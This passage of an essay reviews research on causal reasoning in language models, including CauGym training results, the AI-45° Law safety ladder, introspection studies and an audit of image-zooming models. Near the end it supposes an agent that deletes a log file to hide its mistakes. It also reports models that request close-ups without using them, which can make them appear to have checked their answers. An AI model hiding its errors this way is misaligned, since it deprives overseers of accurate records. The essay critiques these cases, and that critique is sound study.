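The last row is harder to interpret. The model is prompted to output "LACK_CONDITION" if it doesn't have enough information, and every question in the set lacks information needed to answer it. A model that always gave this output would score 100%. Mixing in some complete questions would have shown whether the model can distinguish them from incomplete ones.

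Some of the overall improvement came from fewer unexpected failures, such as endless repetition. The researchers' analysis of failures on CaLM found these in 53% of the cold-start model's answers on NIE. The GRPO model had none. Its remaining errors mostly came from adjusting for the wrong variables or, on PN and PS, from putting the wrong values into the formula.

### A doubtful answer key

All the models without further training did badly on ETT. o3 scored 84% on ATE and 30% on ETT, even though the two require the same amount of calculation when there is nothing to adjust for. Problems with the answer key may partly explain the low ETT scores.

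The paper's main example, about the effect of traffic congestion on "appearance", is the question mentioned earlier whose printed answer seems to be wrong. The solution's ETT of 0.3847 is correct, and its answer is "yes" because that number is positive. But a positive ETT means the imagined change would make the outcome less likely, so the answer should be "no".

Chen and colleagues avoided this mistake in CaLM's example about parents' income. The rule in the CauGym solution would suit ATE questions, where the subtraction goes in the opposite order, so the CauGym researchers may have reused the last line of the ATE template.

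A wrong answer key may not have caused the low scores. CaLM treats the number and the yes/no answer as separate tasks, and if only the number is scored here, the faulty "yes" makes no difference. The sign could still matter, because a model that subtracted in the more natural order would answer −0.3847 and get no credit. The failure analysis also gives evidence of real mistakes, since 62% of the cold-start model's ETT answers used the wrong adjustment set. Chen, Chen and Lu did not publish a similar analysis for o3 or DeepSeek-R1. The GRPO model's 90% doesn't settle the matter either, since the model could have learned a faulty convention that the test shares.

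DeepSeek-R1 reworded the traffic question to ask whether the chance of high appearance would "be reduced", which makes "yes" correct. If it repaired other questions in the same way, this could help explain why its own score rose from 57.0% to 65.2% on the reworded set. But the new version also leaves out the arrow from congestion to appearance, so read literally, it describes a world in which congestion has no effect on appearance.

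### How far the training carries over

Chi and colleagues are much more sceptical about what language models can do. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, presented at NeurIPS 2024, they argue that models manage only "level-1" reasoning, the retrieval of causal knowledge. Their reasons are that predicting text word by word is not inherently causal and that models did significantly worse on CausalProbe 2024, a set of questions based on text too recent for them to have seen much of it.

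CauGym is good evidence against the strongest form of this view. The GRPO model still predicts text word by word, and it can't have memorised answers that depend on randomly generated probabilities. In one printed solution, it correctly identifies stress as the mediator between exercise and sales performance and market demand as a confounder, then averages over market demand correctly. But the question included the graph, and the model had learned the procedure in training. Chi and colleagues also ask whether models can reach causal conclusions that are new to them, which CauGym barely tests.

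Results on other benchmarks suggest that the benefits of the training were fairly specific. The GRPO model improved from 57.7% to 71.9% on CLadder, which also has questions with graphs and probabilities. On CLEAR it rose only from 43.3% to 47.2%, well below GPT-4's score from 2024. On CausalProbe-E, a version of Chi and colleagues' test, it went from 80.3% to 80.5%. Chen, Chen and Lu call this impressive generalisation, but only the CLadder result really supports that. The training did not harm general mathematics, where the average score on three tests stayed at about 73%.

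Lu's group has reported a similar training result for images in CauSight, an EMNLP 2026 paper. The model learns to identify causal relations between things in a picture.

The 93.5% covers only numerical questions on seven quantities, a small part of CaLM's 46 tasks. The method for generating the training data copies CaLM's, so the model practised on very similar problems. The paper uses the traffic question both as a sample of the training data and as the original of a reworded test question. This may just be a convenient illustration, but Chen, Chen and Lu don't describe any check for duplicates.

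The comparison with o3 also favours the trained model. o3 received the question and an instruction to think step by step, while the 14B model had trained on thousands of examples that followed the test's conventions, which matter because answers are scored by exact match. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 71% on CDE and 5% on PS, and Qwen3-235B, though far larger than the 14B model, got 0% on four of the seven tasks. Such scores probably reflect unfamiliar formulas or formatting problems as much as weak causal reasoning.

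Chen, Chen and Lu write that their models are not meant to be general-purpose systems for causal inference. Someone studying a real drug would have to decide which variables matter, draw the graph, and estimate the probabilities from limited data before asking a question like those in CauGym.

The newest outside models in the comparison date from the first half of 2025. No scores were found for late-2026 models on CaLM's numerical tasks, so it is unclear whether current general models would still need this training.

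## How the work connects causality to trustworthy AGI

CauGym's training taught models a skill but no particular values. *Towards AI-45° Law*, a December 2024 position paper by Chao Yang, Lu, Yingchun Wang and Bowen Zhou, gives causality a much larger role. It uses Pearl's ladder to organise research on trustworthy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can.

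Lu also argues on his personal website that causal models hold up better when real-world data change, and that algorithms capable of causal reasoning will contribute "an indispensable part" of AGI. Chen and colleagues begin their paper on CaLM by noting the view that causal reasoning is crucial for human-level machine intelligence. These claims are about capability, and the position paper adds one about safety.

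Under the AI-45° Law, capability and safety should advance at about the same rate. Xinhua Silk Road explains that progress would follow a 45° line on a graph of safety against capability, with room for short departures but not long ones. The angle is figurative because neither axis has an agreed unit, and rescaling either axis would change the angle.

### Three layers and five levels

The Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI sorts safety techniques into three layers, each with a matching rung on Pearl's ladder.

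| Layer | Rung | Question | Examples of techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate alignment | Association | Does the model behave roughly as people want? | Supervised fine-tuning trains it on examples of good answers. Machine unlearning removes harmful knowledge that it has already picked up. |
| Intervenable | Intervention | Can people check what the model is doing and change it? | Scalable oversight gives supervisors tools for judging work that they could not check alone. Mechanistic interpretability traces behaviour to parts of the model's internal workings. |
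| Reflectable | Counterfactuals | Can the system examine and correct its own decisions? | Value reflection has the system weigh its actions against human values. Counterfactual interpretability explains a decision by finding what would have changed it. |

Fine-tuning is linked to association because a model can learn which answers people approve of without learning why. Reflection depends on counterfactuals because a system judging its own decision has to consider what would have happened if it had decided differently.

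The paper also defines five levels of trustworthiness:

- **Perception:** the system takes in its surroundings accurately.
- **Reasoning:** it draws sound conclusions, including causal ones.
- **Decision-making:** it chooses safely when circumstances change.
- **Autonomy:** it regulates its own behaviour without close supervision.
- **Collaboration:** it works reliably with people and other AI systems.

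Yang and colleagues placed OpenAI's o1, released that year, at the reasoning level because it worked through complex problems in steps before answering. But this is mainly a judgment about o1's ability, and a model can reason well without being trustworthy. The paper includes no experiments to test the framework, though Yang and colleagues promise empirical validation in later work.

### The studies it cites

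The position paper's references include three of Lu's earlier studies, but not CaLM or CLEAR. (The "CLEAR" in the list is an unrelated dataset for machine unlearning.)

*CELLO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents 14,094 questions about causal relations between people and objects in photographs, covering all four rungs of CaLM's ladder. GPT-4o did best of the ten models tested, with 59% correct, compared with 38% for guessing. A prompt that led it through the causal graph step by step raised its score to 70%.

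*Quantifying and Mitigating Unimodal Biases in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), another of the three, uses a causal framework to analyse the models themselves. It assesses how far a model's answer about a picture comes from the wording alone or the image alone. Models did poorly on the paper's 12,000 questions, which require several steps of reasoning across text and image.

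In *From Imitation to Introspection*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) study what they call self-consciousness, which they define as a model's ability to use information for decisions and reports and to monitor its own computations. Because this definition is functional, the results don't bear on whether models have experiences. The researchers divide self-consciousness into ten concepts and define these using structural causal games, which extend structural causal models to agents with decisions and goals.

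Their definition of self-reflection is counterfactual. Suppose an agent made decision D for some cause and got utility U, a measure of how well it did by its own goals. It considers what it would have decided if the cause had been different (D\*), and the utility that would have followed (U\*). In simplified notation, it can reflect if

π(D\* | D, cause) × (U\* − U) > 0,

where π is the probability of its arriving at D\*. Since a probability can't be negative, the condition requires U\* to be greater than U. In other words, the agent has found a decision that would have served its goals better.

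The tests are less strict than the definitions. The questions on intention, for example, come from a benchmark about what online shoppers intend, so the models' good scores on them don't show that the models understand their own intentions. Across all ten concepts, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 76.5%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers also shifted the internal activations of three models towards the pattern associated with correct answers. This rarely helped, and strong shifts often did serious damage. Fine-tuning the smallest of the three, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, worked better.

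Later evidence on introspection is somewhat stronger. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers injected known representations into models and examined how the models' self-reports changed. They found "at least a limited, functional form of introspective awareness", most clearly in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the newest models they tested. This is a more direct test than the 2024 questions because the researchers knew what a correct report should mention.

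### Whose causal reasoning?

These studies use causality in two different ways. In CELLO, the model has to answer questions about causes. In the injection experiments, researchers intervene on a model to find out how it works, which doesn't require the model to understand causality. They could do the same with a simple image classifier that can't answer questions.

The three layers of the Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI describe different kinds of things. The bottom layer, "association", describes what the model has learned. The middle layer, "intervention", describes what people can do to the model, and the top layer, "counterfactuals", describes how the system reasons about itself. The techniques also don't fit neatly into these layers. Fine-tuning and unlearning change a model from outside, so they are interventions as much as anything on the middle layer.

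Pearl's ladder also has a mathematical basis that the safety ladder lacks. Data from a lower rung generally can't answer questions on a higher one, but there is no comparable proof that bottom-layer methods can't produce a system that reflects. In CauGym, supervised fine-tuning, a bottom-layer method, more than doubled a model's accuracy on the effect of treatment on the treated (ETT), a counterfactual quantity. The three layers are still a reasonable way to sort techniques, but the analogy doesn't show that safety researchers have to work through them in order.

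A weak score on a causal benchmark can bear on safety if the failure involves the consequences of an action. In one of CELLO's examples, a child who needs to reach something high asks for a chair that an old man is sitting on. A household robot that fetched it could hurt the man. When CELLO turned its questions into unsuitable requests like this, to which the right answer was always "no", the accuracy of one small model, Qwen-VL, dropped from 49% to 4%.

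GPT-4o scored much better, but typically because it replied that it was a language model and couldn't interact with the physical world. That reply would give no protection if someone connected the model to a robot, so a good score can overstate safety. A poor score may also have little to do with safety. For example, failing to calculate a bound on the probability of necessity to four decimal places is unlikely to cause harm.

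Better causal reasoning could also make a system more capable without improving its values. The definition of self-reflection allows this because U measures success by the agent's own goals. Under that definition, an agent that wanted to hide its mistakes would reflect successfully if it asked what would have happened had it deleted a log file, concluded that nobody would have noticed, and deleted the log next time.

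The same paper's definition of harm has a similar gap. A decision is harmful if the agent itself would have fared better without it, so harm to other people counts only if it affects the agent's utility. (The accompanying formula also has the wrong sign: it requires the agent to have fared worse without the decision.)

If a system already has good goals, foresight about consequences should prevent accidents, so training that improves this foresight would make the system both safer and more capable, as the AI-45° Law requires. But this training doesn't supply the good goals, and causal benchmarks don't measure them. Value reflection is meant to fill this gap, though it also requires some account of which values the system should apply.

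### What remains of Pearl's critique

Pearl originally used his ladder partly to criticise AI. Around 2018, he argued that deep learning only fits curves to data and so can't get beyond association. In *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, Wu and Yu (2025) argue that GPT-4 disproved this by answering questions on the upper rungs without a built-in causal model. They report that Pearl admitted in a September 2023 interview that he had been wrong.

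Wu and Yu start their explanation from the fact that training text already contains causal knowledge, as Zečević and colleagues do in their "causal parrots" argument. They partly agree with that argument because they think displaying causal ability is different from having it. They compare language models to the person in John Searle's Chinese room, who answers questions in Chinese without understanding the language. But they also allow that causal inference may be just a very abstract kind of pattern recognition.

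They argue that Pearl's theory remains valuable even though his critique of AI failed. Drawing the causal graph is often the hardest part of an analysis, and language models can suggest candidates or find gaps in a human's graph. Someone who needs a dependable estimate must still collect data and apply the mathematics.

This seems right about the theory, though "disproved" is a little strong given GPT-4's trouble with confounders in CaLM. Pearl's mathematical results still hold, because they concern what follows from a given kind of data, and text full of causal statements is not purely observational data. But Wu and Yu's argument weakens the case for assuming that training can achieve only association, and so the case for the order of the safety layers.

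Peng argues in *The Adversarial Perturbation and Transmission of Differences* that causal theory has influenced language models more through perturbation than through attempts to model the nature of causation. In perturbation, researchers change something in the data and follow the effects. Lu's group has since used this kind of method to check whether models use the evidence they request.

### Auditing models that zoom in

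Some models that work with images can crop and enlarge part of a picture before they answer. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ask whether these close-ups affect the answer. Lu is the corresponding author of the paper, which appeared in the *Findings* of EMNLP 2026.

In the researchers' causal graph, the model's request for a close-up can affect the answer either through the close-up that comes back, as intended, or directly, for instance by making the model more confident in its first guess. To separate these routes, the researchers tested six open models on five benchmarks of fine visual detail, with interventions at three levels.

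- **Policy:** They ran each model with and without the tool. The effect on accuracy ranged from −3.7 points for Qwen3-VL-8B on one benchmark to +21.3 for Mini-o3 on another. DeepEyes gained nothing on any of the five.
- **Trajectory:** They replaced every close-up with a random part of the same picture. On the V\* benchmark, DeepEyes went from 83.3% to 83.8%, while Mini-o3 fell from 87.8% to 23.6%.
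- **Step:** They replaced a single close-up and kept everything before it the same. They did this for three of the models.

Mini-o3's drop in accuracy overstates how much it relied on the pictures, because it often detected that a close-up was wrong and kept requesting more. In 84.8% of its runs, it hit the request limit. Forcing models to answer at that point recovered only some of the lost accuracy.

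The step-level measure uses the gap g between the probabilities of the correct option and the most probable wrong one. "Visual Evidence Gain" is the change in g after the real close-up minus the change after an irrelevant one. For DeepEyes on V\*, the average changes were 0.412 and 0.359, so the gain was 0.053. An irrelevant close-up produced about 87% of the apparent benefit. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the changes were 0.200 and 0.001, so almost all of the benefit came from what the close-up showed.

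The measure estimates a natural indirect effect, one of the quantities that CauGym trained models to calculate. This effect is much easier to estimate here than in medicine because researchers can return a model to exactly the same point and show it either picture.

Wang and colleagues identify two ways models misuse the tool. In "Calling Without Looking", the close-up contributes nothing to the answer, often because the model was already confident of the right one. In "Looking Without Planning", close-ups help, but the model keeps requesting them after it has effectively found the answer, or until it reaches the limit. Calling Without Looking accounted for about 71% of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs on V\*. The "calibrated" runs, which had neither problem, made up 21% but added 7.6 points to accuracy, more than the overall net gain of 6.9.

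The definitions partly explain this concentration. A run counts as calibrated only if at least one close-up moved the model towards the correct answer, so one would expect such runs to show most of the improvement. The label "Calling Without Looking" is also too broad, because it includes runs in which the model did look but every close-up pushed it away from the correct answer.

The researchers suspect the cause is reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. A model that answers correctly gets the same reward whether or not it uses a close-up. They haven't tested this by training models with different rewards. CauGym's reward has the same limitation, since it doesn't depend on whether the written reasoning led to the answer.

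Audits like this bear on safety more directly than a causal benchmark does. DeepEyes usually hasn't checked its answer when it zooms in on a detail, though someone who sees a model do this may assume that it has. But the step-level test requires a model's token probabilities, which outsiders can't get for closed models such as OpenAI's o3.
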